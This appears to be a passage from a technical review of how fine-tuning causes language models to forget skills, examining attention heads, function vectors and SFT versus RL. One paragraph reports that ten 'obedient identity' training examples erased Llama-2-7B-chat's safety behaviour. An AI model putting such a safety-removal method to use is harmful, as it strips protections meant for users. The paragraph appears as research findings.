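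A few layers accounted for most of the importance, while changes in attention were spread more evenly. The layers whose attention changed most were often not the most important ones. Li and colleagues conclude that change and importance are only weakly correlated, but they don't report a correlation coefficient. They show the two profiles side by side and calculate how evenly each is spread over the layers, but a difference in spread is weak evidence about whether the two peak in the same layers.

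The comparison is also rough because a layer's importance includes its feed-forward block, while the measure of change covers only attention. Li and colleagues had a change score for each head and an importance score for each edge, so they could have compared the two head by head. They also measured importance for the task the model had just learned, but explaining forgetting requires knowing which heads the old task relied on.

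The average KL divergence in a layer was also suspiciously large in Llama-3.2-1B, at roughly 7 to 10, compared with 0 to 1 in Llama-2-7B. A head that used to give one token all its attention would reach 7 only if that token now received less than 1 percent. Such large average changes across whole layers seem unlikely in a model that was getting better at its task. A few rows with extremely small new weights may dominate the average.

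### Tasks that share components

Li and colleagues also tested how training on one task affects another. For each pair of datasets from different kinds of task, they compared the two lists of 400 top edges and measured how much performance on the second task changed after training on the first. The lists shared 30 to 43 percent of their edges, which is far above chance, unlike the overlaps between sets of heads discussed earlier. Two random lists of 400 edges from GPT-2 small would share about five edges, or 1 percent.

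The paper reports that greater overlap went with greater loss in all four models, but its figures for the 24 pairs support this only in part. If every listed change is a loss, the correlation is about 0.55 for Qwen2-0.5B and 0.26 for Llama-3.2-1B, but −0.06 for GPT-2 small and −0.28 for Llama-2-7B. The paper gives 0.5 for GPT-2 small. Some of the changes may be gains, which would alter these correlations. Some pairs also clearly depart from the reported pattern. After Llama-2-7B learned SQuAD, its performance on Tatoeba fell by 87.8 percent, although the two tasks shared only 3.5 percent of their top edges. Its performance on Yelp, which shared 46.8 percent with SQuAD, changed by 2.2 percent.

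Sharing components isn't harmful in itself. Fine-tuning GPT-2 small to judge Yelp reviews raised its score on SST-2's film reviews by 47 percent, and the two tasks shared 45 percent of their top edges. This fits the gradient interference account, in which training on one task can help or harm another that relies on the same weights.

To test whether the shared components caused the losses, Li and colleagues froze them while training on the first task. Performance on the second task was better than after ordinary fine-tuning in all nine tests, by between 2 and 84 percent:

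| Trained on | Tested on | Gain in Llama-3.2-1B | Gain in Qwen2-0.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | Question answering | 41.9% | 83.8% |
| Sentiment | Translation | 7.9% | 78.0% |
| Question answering | Translation | 45.7% | 84.3% |
| Translation | Question answering | 3.5% | 44.5% |
| Translation | Sentiment | Not reported | 2.1% |

These percentages are relative to the score after ordinary fine-tuning, not to the performance lost. In Qwen2-0.5B, for example, training on SST-2 lowered performance on KDE4 by 88 percent. An original score of 100 would fall to 12, and a 78 percent gain would then raise it to 21, restoring about a tenth of the loss. After a smaller loss, the same percentage gain would restore a much larger share.

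Li and colleagues used random edges as a control for patching, but they report no control in which they froze the same number of random components. Han and colleagues' experiments showed that freezing any large part of a model can reduce forgetting. Li and colleagues also don't report how well the models learned the first task with the shared components frozen, so some of the benefit may have come from learning less. They tested only the two models for which the figures show a positive link between overlap and loss. The result makes it plausible that shared components contribute to forgetting, but it doesn't show that they matter more than others. The frozen components also included feed-forward blocks, so the heads' role is unknown.

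### Induction heads and retrieval heads

If forgetting damages particular functional groups, their members should score lower on the usual tests after fine-tuning. Few studies report such before-and-after measurements for named groups, and most of those that do look at long-context training and don't measure forgetting. (Function-vector heads are an exception, since researchers have tracked how that set shifts as a model learns one task after another.)

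Li and colleagues counted induction heads in each fine-tuned model, using a sequence of 50 random tokens repeated once. GPT-2 small had 24 after training on each of five datasets and 26 after training on Yelp. Llama-2-7B had 15 after training on SQuAD and 49 to 61 after training on the other five datasets.

The rule for counting explains at least part of this pattern. After ranking the heads by induction score, they looked for an elbow, the rank at which the curve of scores bends most sharply. The number of heads they kept was

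K = max(min(K_elbow, K_0.1), K_0.3)

where K_elbow is the elbow's rank, and K_0.1 and K_0.3 are the numbers of heads scoring above 0.1 and 0.3. They searched for the elbow only among the top 20 percent of heads. In GPT-2 small, that is about 29 heads, so the count can't go higher unless more than 29 heads score above 0.3. This makes the steady count of 24 less informative.

In a larger model, a shift in the elbow can change the count a lot. Suppose 15 heads score above 0.3 and 55 score above 0.1. The rule keeps 50 heads if the elbow is at rank 50 but only 15 if it moves to rank 12, even though the number of heads above each cut-off stays the same. The count of 15 in Llama-2-7B implies that no more than 15 heads scored above 0.3. But it doesn't show that SQuAD training destroyed the other induction heads, and Li and colleagues give no count for the original model.

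This table extends the earlier comparison of induction heads with task-important heads (those touched by the top 400 edges) to all six datasets in two models. The numbers of shared heads are approximate, converted from percentages, and stand next to the numbers expected by chance:

| Dataset | GPT-2 small: induction heads | Shared | Expected | Llama-2-7B: induction heads | Shared | Expected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
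| Yelp | 26 | 10 | 18.2 | 53 | 4 | 13.6 |
| SST-2 | 24 | 2 | 13.3 | 52 | 0 | 4.8 |
| SQuAD | 24 | 14 | 16.3 | 15 | 10 | 4.0 |
| CoQA | 24 | 19 | 18.2 | 61 | 12 | 13.5 |
| KDE4 | 24 | 9 | 16.5 | 58 | 0 | 9.4 |
| Tatoeba | 24 | 8 | 15.5 | 49 | 0 | 4.2 |

In GPT-2 small, only CoQA reaches the overlap expected by chance, and it exceeds that by very little. Most of the other overlaps are below chance, as are all 12 in the two models not shown here. Induction heads and task-important heads may tend to be in different layers, which would lower the overlap. The clear exception is Llama-2-7B after SQuAD, where 10 of the 15 induction heads were important to the task. This result makes sense because finding an answer in a passage involves matching text, but it is one case out of 24.

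Retrieval heads seem fairly stable. In the usual test, a researcher hides a sentence, the "needle", in a long text, and the model has to repeat it. *Revealing the Learning Dynamics of Long-Context Continual Pre-training* (2026) describes how each head is scored. A head gets credit for a token if, while the model writes that token, the head attends most to the same token in the needle. A head that does this for six tokens of a ten-token needle scores 0.6.

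*Retrieval Head Mechanistically Explains Long-Context Factuality* (2024) compared base models with versions given chat tuning or further pre-training. The heads' retrieval scores correlated above 0.8 between a base model and its variants, but below 0.1 between models from different families. *Head Dimension Matters in Language Models for Long-Context Retrieval* (2026) examined small models before and after training on a further 8 billion tokens. With heads of width 128, the average number of retrieval heads rose from 4 to 7, and none of the original ones disappeared. With heads of width 256, the average stayed at 8.33, and 8 of these were the same heads as before.

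Training can also be designed to strengthen retrieval heads. *From Interpretability to Performance* (2026) trained models to reject answers they had produced with their retrieval heads masked. The average retrieval score rose from 0.017 to 0.020 in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and from 0.020 to 0.021 in Qwen3-8B.

One would expect retrieval heads to do well in further pre-training, because it covers varied text and long documents give the model practice in finding information. The evidence above therefore doesn't show that these heads survive a sequence of unrelated tasks.

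A change in a group's membership doesn't necessarily mean the model has lost a skill, either. *When Do Attention Circuits Form?* (2026) followed induction heads through the pre-training of three models, two with about a billion parameters and a mixture-of-experts model of similar scale. The models learned induction early and never lost it, but the heads performing it kept changing. Some of the strongest induction heads stopped showing the induction pattern entirely, and other heads took over.

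Theory suggests that the effect of fine-tuning depends on which part of a head changes. Lee, Sohn and Lee (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Without Forgetting In-Context Learning*, analysed simplified models whose attention has no softmax. They found that fine-tuning all the attention weights to answer without examples could damage in-context learning, the ability to pick up a task from examples in the prompt. Training only the value matrix improved answers without examples while preserving in-context learning. Their experiments on synthetic and real data supported these findings. Counting every changed head as equally disrupted would miss this difference.

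### A circuit before and after harmful training

*Neuroplasticity and Corruption in Model Mechanisms* (Chhabra, Zhu and Khalili, 2025) is the most detailed study of named groups. It examines the circuit that completes the sentence about Mary and John with "Mary", which Wang and colleagues found in GPT-2 small. Chhabra and colleagues fine-tuned the model on similar sentences, with right or wrong endings, and traced the circuit again.

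Three passes through the data with the right endings raised the average gap between the scores of the right and wrong names from about 3.6 to 11.6. The name movers, which copy the right name to the output, attended less to the wrong name and wrote the right one more strongly. One backup head became a regular name mover, and its direct contribution rose from 0.4 to 1.8. The negative name movers, which lower the score of the right name, also became stronger. A head can therefore change a lot while the skill improves.

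Chhabra and colleagues then trained the original model on sentences that ended with a random name. After three passes over this data, the model still scored the right name slightly higher than the others. In one example, "Mary" scored 21.70 and "Elizabeth", which wasn't in the sentence, scored 21.40. The name movers were the most affected heads and could no longer copy the right name, but the cause was in the S-inhibition heads, earlier in the circuit. These normally steer the name movers away from "John", and after the training they steered them away from both names in the sentence.

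After five passes of training on sentences that ended with the repeated name, "John", the average gap was −11.1, so the model strongly preferred the wrong name. The name movers now copied "John" and the negative name movers suppressed it, both reversing their earlier preference. Ablating the S-inhibition heads no longer made a significant difference.

To test whether these changes affected the answer, Chhabra and colleagues copied each head's attention pattern from the damaged model into the original one. The largest effects came mainly from heads in the circuit, so changes in a small number of known heads were enough to harm this skill. This is stronger evidence than a correlation between layers, but the training data directly taught the model to give wrong answers on the task. In ordinary forgetting, the damage is a side effect of learning something else, and it may be much more spread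 out. When Chhabra and colleagues fine-tuned the model on general datasets instead, the circuit became stronger.

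## Is an old skill erased, or does the model fail to call it up?

When a fine-tuned model fails at an old task, training may have overwritten the attention heads and other weights that performed it, or they may have survived but the input no longer triggers them. A better prompt or a few training examples can bring back a skill that survived, but the model has to relearn one that was erased. Experiments since 2025 suggest that much sudden forgetting is a failure to call up the skill, while the skill itself is lost more slowly. They provide less evidence about whether the attention heads themselves survive.

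### Two ways to lose a skill

Jiang and colleagues, who measured the fall in Llama-2-7B-chat's HellaSwag score described in the first section, separate the two explanations with a formula. Let x be the input, y the answer and θ the task that the model takes the input to be. (θ no longer stands for the weights here.) Then

P(y | x) = sum over θ of P(y | x, θ) × P(θ | x)

P(θ | x) is the probability that the model calls up task θ when given input x, and P(y | x, θ) is the probability that it then gives answer y. Overwriting lowers P(y | x, θ), while failed activation lowers P(θ | x).

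Suppose we prompt a model for the opposite of "hot". The model recognises the task with probability 0.9. If it does, it answers "cold" with probability 0.9, and no other task would produce "cold", so the probability of the right answer is 0.81. If fine-tuning lowers either factor to 0.3, the probability falls to 0.27, and we can't tell from the test score which factor changed. We could find out by telling the model directly which task to perform. The probability would rise to 0.9 if only recognition had failed, but only to 0.3 if the model had become bad at finding opposites.

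### How to extract a function vector

A function vector is a way of telling the model which task to perform without using words. Todd and colleagues introduced the method in 2023, and Jiang and colleagues follow it closely:

1. Give the model prompts containing ten worked examples of a task. Average each head's output at the last token over the prompts that the model answers correctly.
2. Shuffle the answers among the examples, so that a prompt about opposites might pair "tall" with "cold". The examples no longer reveal the task, and the model usually answers wrongly.
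3. Run the shuffled prompt again, replacing one head's output with its average from step 1. The rise in the probability of the right answer is that head's causal effect. If the probability goes from 0.05 to 0.25, the effect is 0.20.
4. Average these effects over several tasks and keep the ten heads with the largest. The sum of their average outputs on one task is that task's function vector.

The vector is as wide as the residual stream, so an experimenter can add it at any layer. On three tasks, including finding opposites, adding the right vector to the original Llama-2-7B-chat clearly improved its answers to prompts without examples. Random vectors had a negligible effect.

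Step 4 averages over tasks, so every task uses the same ten heads, and only their outputs differ. This is a simplification. *Function-Vector Heads Are Two Populations* (2026) divides such heads into writers, which support the right answer, and cancellers, which work against it. One group of heads that acted as cancellers on a rule-following task supported correct answers when the task was to find opposites, so a head's role can depend on the task.

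### What happened to the vectors during fine-tuning

Jiang and colleagues built six sequences of five tasks each. Two sequences contained classification tasks, two contained tasks that require written answers (such as summarising), and two mixed both kinds. They used 1,000 training examples per task and tested the models on four general benchmarks, with no worked examples in the prompt or with five. The table gives the change in the average score, in points, after one classification sequence and one writing sequence:

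| Model | Classification, no examples | Classification, five examples | Writing, no examples | Writing, five examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-chat | −4.48 | −19.60 | −3.35 | −9.48 |
| Llama-2-13B-chat | +2.38 | −4.90 | −5.13 | −12.18 |
| Llama-3-8B-chat | −5.20 | −8.60 | −10.70 | −16.26 |
| Mistral-7B-instruct | −0.75 | −5.87 | −5.18 | −12.71 |

They conclude that learning to write answers causes more forgetting than learning to classify. That holds for three of these models, but Llama-2-7B-chat forgot more after learning to classify.

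After each task, they extracted the function vectors for the general benchmarks again and measured their cosine similarity to the originals. Benchmark scores tended to fall and recover with the similarity. For HellaSwag during one writing sequence, similarity accounted for 87 percent of the variation in the score (R² = 0.873). That figure covers one benchmark and at most six versions of one model, the original and one after each task.

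A broader comparison used 40 data points per benchmark, from several models and sequences. Function-vector similarity correlated with performance on HellaSwag, CommonsenseQA and the instruction-following benchmark Alpaca, but not on Object Count, where there was no general forgetting. The distance between the old and new weights and the similarity of the last layer's vectors both correlated less closely with performance.

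Some lost skills came back without any training on them. Llama-2-7B-chat's score on Object Count fell to 67 percent of its original value after the second task in a sequence, then rose to 122 percent two tasks later. Erasure would not explain a recovery like this. But the score measures how closely the text of an answer matches a reference, and it started at only about 27 out of 100, so the changes may partly reflect how the model worded its answers.

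### Adding the old vector and subtracting the new one

To test whether the changes in the vectors cause the forgetting, Jiang and colleagues took a benchmark's function vector from the original model and added it to the fine-tuned model's residual stream. The HellaSwag score rose by 7.3 points on average. They also tried subtracting the function vector of the task the model had just learned, which raised one model's HellaSwag score after the fifth task from 39.5 to 49.1.

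They conclude that forgetting comes mainly from changes in P(θ | x), where new functions overshadow the old one but don't overwrite it. Subtraction is the stronger evidence for this because it adds nothing from the old model. If removing the new task's signal improves an old skill, the fine-tuned model must have retained some of that skill.

The gain from adding the old vector is probably somewhat inflated, because the researchers tried five layers (3, 6, 9, 12 and 15) and reported the best result, on a benchmark cut to 190 questions. If adding a vector changed 20 answers from right to wrong or the reverse, purely at random, the net change would have a standard deviation of about 4.5 answers, or 2.4 points. The best of five independent attempts would then show an average gain of about 2.7 points. Chance alone is therefore unlikely to explain the full 7.3-point gain, but it could explain part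 of it. *How Few-Shot Examples Add Up* (2026) also searches over layers, as well as scaling factors, to score a vector's quality. Choosing the layer on one set of questions and measuring the gain on another would remove the bias.

Recovery was also incomplete. The original Llama-2-7B-chat scored about 58 on HellaSwag, so if the experiment used that model, subtraction recovered roughly half of the lost score. The rest could be missing because the skill was really damaged, or because the vector is only a rough substitute for the missing signal.

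The training method also makes a finding that functions survive more likely. Jiang and colleagues applied LoRA only to the query and value matrices, so the feed-forward blocks, which probably do much of the computation that turns a recognised task into an answer, kept their original weights. Full fine-tuning changes those weights too, and might damage P(y | x, θ) more.

Every model in the table lost more with five worked examples in the prompt than with none, even though examples should make a task easier to recognise. After the classification sequence, Llama-2-7B-chat lost 34.7 points on HellaSwag with examples and 10.5 without. Jiang and colleagues attribute this to training that tied prompts too closely to the new task's function. If so, fine-tuning damaged the model's ability to work out the task from examples, a skill that itself depends on attention heads.

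### Do the causal heads survive?

Restoring a skill with a function vector shows only that later layers can still use the vector, not that the heads that produce it are intact. The experimenter takes the ten heads' combined output from the old model, so the same heads in the fine-tuned model may have lost the ability to produce it. In that case, the model fails to call up the skill because training has overwritten some of the heads that activate it. The paper's own diagram of forgetting places the change in these heads.

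In Appendix F, Jiang and colleagues repeat the search for causal heads as Llama-2-7B-chat learns a sequence of writing tasks. They describe the change in these heads as gradual and slight. The appendix lists 15 heads for each of six versions of the model. Any two lists share between 8 and 12 heads, compared with 0.2 expected by chance. Head 1 in layer 14 comes first in every list, and three other heads appear in all six. Most of the important heads therefore keep a causal role, but others replace a few of them on the list. Without repeated searches of an unchanged model, one can't tell how much of this turnover is noise.

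The heads used for the function vectors are a partly different set. For the two Llama 2 models, the researchers took the ten heads from Todd and colleagues' work and kept them fixed. Three of the ten for Llama-2-7B-chat appear in none of the six lists. If a task's function moved to heads outside the fixed set, the vector would appear to weaken even though other heads could still produce the same signal.

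In *Grow, Don't Overwrite* (2026), by contrast, a model kept only five of its ten original causal heads for a task, but its function vector had a cosine similarity of 0.95 with the original. Similar vectors are therefore evidence that the combined signal has survived, but much weaker evidence that the individual heads have.

### Training that holds the vectors steady

If shifting function vectors cause forgetting, preventing the shift should reduce it. Jiang and colleagues add two penalties to the usual training loss:

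loss = −log P(y | x) + α₁ × L_FV + α₂ × L_KL

The first penalty, L_FV, adds up the squared changes in the ten causal heads' outputs since the previous task, which pushes the heads to respond to the new inputs much as before. The second penalty, L_KL, uses the model from before the current task, with the new task's function vector added at layer 9. It is the KL divergence between the current model's predictions and those of this older model. It encourages the model to learn the task by calling up a function it already has. The chosen settings were α₁ = 1 and α₂ = 0.08.

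They combined the method with four existing ways of reducing forgetting and tested it on four task sequences. In Llama-2-7B-chat, it raised general scores by an average of 5.44 points without examples and 17.52 points with them. The largest effects nearly cancelled the damage. After the classification sequence, ordinary LoRA training left the five-example average at 27.7, and the penalties raised it to 53.2, close to the original 54.4. (These averages cover six benchmarks instead of four.)

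Performance on the newly learned tasks usually changed little, though the changes in Llama-2-7B-chat ranged from a gain of 12.13 points to a loss of 8.77. General scores improved less consistently in other models. Mistral's, for example, fell by 2.41 points after one mixed sequence when it was tested without examples.

These results support using function vectors as a training target, but they don't settle what causes forgetting. A penalty that keeps the heads' outputs stable would also help if fine-tuning had overwritten the heads. A simpler method, averaging the old and new weights, raised the same five-example score by 16.55 points, compared with 25.53 for the penalties. Averaging also kept the function vectors more stable, although it doesn't use them. Stable vectors may therefore be a sign that a model has changed less overall.

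### Evidence that knowledge outlasts the failure

Experiments that don't use function vectors also test whether knowledge remains. In *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models*, Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025) trained a model on facts about 100,000 invented people and taught it to answer questions about them. They then taught it facts about 20,000 new people. Within 150 training steps, accuracy on the original people fell from nearly 100 percent to about 10 percent.

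To see what remained, they briefly retrained the model on questions about half of the original people and tested it on the other half. The retraining questions didn't contain the answers to the test, so a model that had lost the facts should have scored close to zero. The model scored nearly 100 percent when retrained after the first 150 steps of training on the new people, and 96 percent when retrained at the end of that training. Zheng and colleagues call this spurious forgetting and say the model had lost its "task alignment", the ability to apply what it knew to the question format.

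Their safety experiment is more dramatic but less conclusive than the one with invented people. Ten examples with instructions to take on an obedient identity reduced Llama-2-7B-chat's safety score from 100 percent to zero, and ten examples of refusals raised it back to about 99 percent. But refusing is a simple behaviour, and ten examples might be enough to teach it again. Relearning can't explain the result with invented people, because the model could not learn a person's birthday from questions about other people.

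Sometimes the model gives an answer in a form that the test doesn't accept. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing but Not Saying*, fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on medical questions, and its score on the general quiz TriviaQA fell from 65.0 to 44.0 percent. Its accuracy on the same facts in multiple-choice form barely changed. They then examined 300 questions that the model answered correctly before fine-tuning but not after. In 77.3 percent of cases, the new answer was too long or in the wrong format, and some of the others were plainly wrong. Putting four worked examples in the prompt recovered 90 percent of the 300 answers.

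Llama-2-7B-chat, by contrast, did worse when its prompt contained examples, so prompting isn't a reliable test of whether a skill survives. Examples can correct the format of a model's answers, but they help much less if fine-tuning has damaged the model's ability to learn from them.

### Hidden facts and eroding facts

A model can also recover old facts while training only on new ones. In *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic*, Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026) trained a small transformer to answer questions about two sets of invented people, A and B. Each set had its own list of possible answers, such as home towns. They then trained the model only on new people whose answers came from B's list. Recall of A collapsed before the model had learned the new facts, partly recovered as it learned them, and then slowly declined.

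They explain this with a simplified memory in which each fact i has a key, the vector that the model uses to look it up:

k_i = √α μ + √(1 − α) e_i

Here μ is the part that all keys have in common (every question about a home town has similar wording), e_i is specific to the person, and α sets how much of the key is shared. When the model learns new facts, its internal vector h for every old fact moves by approximately

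change in h ≈ −ηα × average gradient over the new facts

The shift is the same for all old facts. Suppose the right answer for someone in group A is Boston, which scores 5, while Chicago scores 3 and Leeds, from group B's list, scores 2. If the shift adds 4 to every answer on B's list, Leeds rises to 6 and becomes the top answer. Boston still scores higher than Chicago, so removing the shift brings back the right answer. If training instead lowers Boston's score to 2.5, Chicago will still score higher than Boston after any shift towards B's list is removed.

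The shift at first helps the model choose answers from the right list. Later it interferes, because the network rescales its internal vectors to a fixed size, so a large shared component shrinks the components that distinguish one person from another. Training then reverses the shift, and the old facts reappear. Meanwhile, smaller changes specific to each fact accumulate and cause the slow decline.

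When Palit and colleagues subtracted the average change in the token scores, the collapse disappeared and only the slow decline remained. The shift came mostly from the heads' value and output matrices, and little came from queries and keys. Comparing only attention patterns could therefore have missed most of the cause.

They also tested OLMo 2 1B, a pretrained language model. Its recall of known facts collapsed when it learned either random facts about invented people or the makers of real products, but recovered only in the first case. A product's type is a clue to its maker, so the common shift stays useful in the second case and training never reverses it. Removing the largest single direction from each weight update restored most of the old facts in both cases, while removing a random direction of the same size had no effect. The edit did more than partly return the model to its old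 weights, because the edited model recalled more old facts than the unedited one at the same accuracy on new facts. However, they tested only one pretrained model, and the experiments concern facts, which may behave differently from skills such as reasoning.

Slow relearning can also be mistaken for erasure. *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models* (2026) studies a network that learned an artificial grammar and then trained on data with some of the rules deleted. The longer it trained on this data, the longer it later took to start using the deleted rules again. This delay began to grow while a simple classifier could still read the relevant information from the network's activity almost perfectly. For the lowest-level rules, relearning took longer than learning from scratch, because training first had to undo their suppression.

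None of these findings rules out permanent loss. Zheng and colleagues' model lost about 4 percent of its facts even by the lenient test of retraining, and the slow decline in Palit and colleagues' experiments continued after the common shift was gone. *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* finds that new facts interfere with old ones that have similar keys, but notes that this may damage recall without erasing the knowledge.

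### Do similar or dissimilar tasks cause more forgetting?

Jiang and colleagues also compared the function vector of each new task with those of the benchmarks before training. The less similar the vectors were, the more the model forgot. Li and colleagues, however, report more forgetting between dissimilar tasks when those tasks share more components.

There is stronger evidence that overlap can be harmful in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, which varies the overlap deliberately. The researchers taught a model the countries of 10,000 invented places, whose names ranged from random codes to blends of real city names such as "Bergadena". The more closely the model's internal vectors for the new names resembled those for real cities, the more existing facts it forgot:

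| Type of name | Similarity to real cities | Accuracy lost on old facts (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Random code | 0.45 | 2.1 |
| Blend with two parts replaced | 0.58 | 3.8 |
| Blend with one part replaced | 0.64 | 7.2 |
| Blend of real names | 0.71 | 10.3 |

With a million new facts, blended names caused a loss of 39 points, while random codes never cost more than 4. The paper explains this with a product. Learning a new fact changes the score of answer y to an old question by approximately

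η × (effect of the new answer on y) × (k_new · k_old)

The new fact does little harm if the keys hardly overlap, whatever its answer. If they overlap a lot, the effect depends on the answers. Learning that Bergadena is in Greece pushes Milan's answer towards Greece, which is harmful because Milan is in Italy. The same push would not harm the answer for Athens, which is in Greece.

The same reasoning can reconcile the findings about tasks. Function-vector similarity measures whether two tasks need similar outputs from the heads, while component overlap measures whether they use the same parts of the model. The greatest harm should come when two tasks use the same parts but need different outputs:

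| | Similar outputs needed | Different outputs needed |
|---|---|---|
| Few shared components | Little effect | Little effect |
| Many shared components | Little harm, perhaps a benefit | Most forgetting |

Jiang and colleagues calculated every vector from the same ten heads, so their measure could detect different outputs but not different heads. Li and colleagues measured how many components tasks shared, but they compared only unlike tasks, such as translation and judging sentiment, which probably needed different outputs. The two studies could therefore have reached the bottom-right cell in different ways. Measuring both output differences and shared components on the same pairs of tasks would test this explanation.

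It also fits older work on smaller networks. Jiang and colleagues cite two papers as linking higher similarity to more forgetting, but both report a more complicated pattern. In *Anatomy of Catastrophic Forgetting* (2020), image classifiers forgot most when the old and new tasks were moderately similar. *Continual Learning in the Teacher-Student Setup* (2021) separates how similar two tasks' features are from how similarly the tasks turn features into answers. If either is held fixed, forgetting typically peaks at an intermediate level of the other. *The Joint Effect of Task Similarity and Overparameterization on Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024) derives a similar peak for linear regression, but only when the model has enough spare parameters.

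The choice of similarity measure may matter too. In *Steerable but Not Decodable*, Nadaf (2026) tested how well cosine similarity between function vectors predicts whether they transfer. Cosine similarity explained at most 1.1 percent more of the variation in transfer than task identity alone. Nadaf was not studying forgetting, but the result is a reason to be cautious about using cosine similarity to predict which tasks will interfere with each other.

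The result can also depend on when the model is tested. In Palit and colleagues' small transformer, training on new answers from B's list alone made recall of A collapse and then partly recover. When the new answers came from both lists, recall of both A and B declined slowly and steadily. An early test would therefore show more forgetting of A when the new answers were unlike A's, even though much of that loss was temporary.

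## Does reinforcement learning damage heads less than supervised fine-tuning?

Models often forget less after reinforcement learning (RL) than after supervised fine-tuning (SFT), although gentler SFT can remove much of this difference. Some evidence suggests that RL also leaves more attention heads in their old roles. But in the most direct head-by-head comparison, the RL model was trained from the SFT model, and the analysis was designed to find heads that handle the new task, not those that support the skills the model might forget.

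### Staying close to the original model

In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) trained dozens of versions of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on mathematics, science questions or tool use, with either SFT or RL. They measured forgetting on six unrelated benchmarks. The RL models' benchmark scores barely changed as they improved at the new task, whereas the SFT models' benchmark scores fell by the time they reached similar performance on that task.

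They argue that RL causes less forgetting because it changes the model's answers less. They computed the KL divergence between the original and tuned models' answers to questions from the new task, and found that models with a larger divergence had forgotten more. The divergence accounted for 96 percent of the variation in forgetting in a small image classifier and 71 percent in the language models. In the classifier, the size of the changes in weights or internal activity accounted for only 34 to 58 percent.

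Suppose a model answers a question with "4" 60 percent of the time, "four" 30 percent of the time and something wrong otherwise. RL that rewards both correct forms removes the wrong answers and can leave the other two in their old proportions, at 67 and 33 percent. SFT on data that always has "four" pushes that answer to 100 percent. Both models are now always right, but the divergence of the new answers from the old ones is log₂(1/0.9) = 0.15 bits after RL and log₂(1/0.3) = 1.74 bits after SFT. (This is KL divergence in the opposite direction from the one above. It predicted forgetting in the classifier almost as well, at 93 percent.)

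If this explanation is right, SFT should cause as little forgetting as RL when its training answers are close to the model's original outputs. Shenfeld and colleagues used SFT to train the classifier on correct labels that were as close as possible to its original outputs, and this caused less forgetting than RL.

*Retaining by Doing* (2025) also finds more forgetting after SFT than after RL, but its simplified analysis suggests that this depends on the original model. SFT can cause less forgetting than RL if the distribution of the model's answers has a single peak. RL causes less forgetting if the distribution has several peaks, which is probably closer to how language models behave.

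### Gentle SFT and forgetful RL

The gap in forgetting between SFT and RL depends heavily on the training settings. *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain* (Joshi, Srebro and Malach, 2026) compared two SFT runs that taught a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model to use tools. The run with the lower learning rate and smaller batches scored 1.03 points lower on the new task but retained 9.27 points more on old tasks. In another experiment, well-tuned SFT matched RL on the new task with essentially no forgetting. Shenfeld and colleagues had also varied their settings and compared the best trade-offs, so poor tuning explains their result only if they missed settings that cause less forgetting.

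The training data matter too. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) trained a smaller Qwen model and a Gemma model on answers written by a larger Qwen model. Gemma forgot more broadly, which the paper attributes to a poorer match between the answers and the model learning from them. After SFT, the smaller Qwen model outperformed the RL models on GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard science questions outside the training data.

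RL can also cause severe forgetting. Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization*, trained models that handle images and text on a sequence of five recent reasoning tasks, and standard RL forgot catastrophically. Penalising KL divergence on the current task didn't help. They argue that the divergence on old tasks is what matters, and prove that

change in old score ≤ B × √(H × D / 2)

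where B is the range of possible scores, H is the maximum answer length in tokens, and D is the average divergence per token on the old task, using natural logarithms. With scores from 0 to 1, answers of up to 100 tokens and a divergence of 0.001, the score could change by up to 0.22. This is only an upper limit, so a model with a larger divergence may still forget less.

Divergence on the new task doesn't reliably predict forgetting in every setting either. In *Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities* (2026), higher divergence correlated with more forgetting on one dataset but often with less on another, though each correlation used only six data points.

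### Finding the heads with learned masks

Rojas Nunez, Sawant and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting*, looked inside the model for differences between the effects of SFT and RL. They trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on science questions with SFT, then trained that model further with Dr.GRPO, an RL method that samples a group of answers to each question (64 here) and makes those that score above the group's average more probable.

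To find the heads involved, they used a form of activation patching in which training chooses what to patch. Each of the model's 576 heads gets a mask value m between 0 and 1, which mixes the head's activity from two runs:

mixed activity = (1 − m) × activity on the original question + m × activity on the altered question

The altered question is a chemistry question with a different answer key, molecule or type of task. The two questions form a triplet with a target answer, the one the model should give if the altered information gets through. If swapping the answer key moves the right answer from A to C, for example, the mask should select heads that make the model answer C when they receive their activity from the altered run. Training adjusts the masks to minimise

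loss = −log P(target answer) + λ × sum of all mask values

The first term favours selecting heads that carry the altered information, and the second penalises each selected head. Training gradually pushes the masks towards 0 or 1, and the selected heads form the circuit. Rojas Nunez and colleagues ran this search separately on the original, SFT and RL models. Each model's circuit alone did at least as well as the full model on their measure.

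They call a head vulnerable if

m_SFT < m_RL − δ

where δ is a margin. The name is misleading, because the definition leaves out the original model. A head with a mask of 0 in the original model, 0 after SFT and 1 after RL counts as vulnerable, although SFT did nothing to it. The definition also can't identify heads that RL damages more than SFT does. The overlap with the original circuit is therefore a better measure of what each method preserved.

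### How much of the original circuit survived

The original circuit contained 297 heads, just over half of the total. The SFT circuit included 52 percent of them and the RL circuit 68 percent. But circuits this large overlap a lot by chance. A random set the size of the SFT circuit would include 46 percent of the original heads, and one the size of the RL circuit would include 51 percent:

| | SFT | RL |
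|---|---|---|
| Heads in the circuit | about 265 | about 296 |
| Original heads kept | 52% | 68% |
| Expected by chance | 46% | 51% |
| Excess over chance | 6 points | 17 points |
| Jaccard overlap with the original circuit | 0.38 | 0.52 |

The RL circuit's larger size alone would be expected to produce about a third of the 16-point gap between the methods. The remaining 11 points are too many for random selection of heads to explain, but they could still come from noise in the search or in training. RL also replaced about 95 of the circuit's original 297 heads with about as many new ones.

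The gap appeared mainly in models that had learned the new task well. When accuracy on the science questions was below 50 percent, SFT and RL preserved similar shares of the circuit. The heads lost under SFT were spread over all layers, with more in the middle and late ones.

Rojas Nunez and colleagues also followed the circuit over two passes through the training data (epochs), and scored how strongly its heads influenced the answer when the answer key changed:

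| | SFT, epoch 1 | SFT, epoch 2 | RL, epoch 1 | RL, epoch 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original heads kept | 63.5% | 59.0% | 69.8% | 72.5% |
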